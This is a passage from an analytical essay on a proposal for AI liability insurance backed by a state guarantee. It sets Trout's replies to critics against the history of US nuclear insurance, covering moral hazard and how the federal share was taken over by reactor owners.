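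Critics including Anton Leicht worry that private oversight will displace public regulation, since a government that relied on the mutual might never hire enough experts to check it. Trout answers that the two can support each other. The threat of government action can keep private inspectors strict, and insurers can test rules that governments later adopt. He cites airbags, which insurers promoted before lobbying for a legal requirement. The nuclear example supports him only in part. ANI's inspections supplement those of a regulator that already has its own experts and legal powers, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if an insurer began inspecting before such a regulator existed.

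A state guarantee could also make developers less careful, because a developer saves nothing by preventing damage beyond the share it must pay for. Trout thinks this matters little if the limit on liability is high, because beyond a certain level of damage, a larger possible loss would hardly change what companies spend on safety. That may be true of safeguards that would stop a cyberattack of any size, but it is less convincing for measures that only limit the damage, such as a way to shut down thousands of agents quickly.

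Trout and colleagues want governments to demand security and transparency in return for the guarantee, and perhaps a fee. They contrast the nuclear system with the American terrorism insurance program, which they call a straight subsidy, and they cite evidence of moral hazard in that program. They also say the government pays the third layer of nuclear losses, above the insurers and the industry, but according to the NRC, the federal promise effectively ended for large reactors in 1982. By then, 80 reactors could each owe $5 million after an accident and private insurers offered $160 million, which together reached the old limit of $560 million.

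If an accident now cost more than the industry's maximum, Congress would have to review it and decide what to do, but it has committed no money in advance. Reactor owners took over the state's share only once there were 80 reactors to divide it among. Five AI developers would each have to promise almost $20 billion to replace a $98 billion guarantee in the same way.
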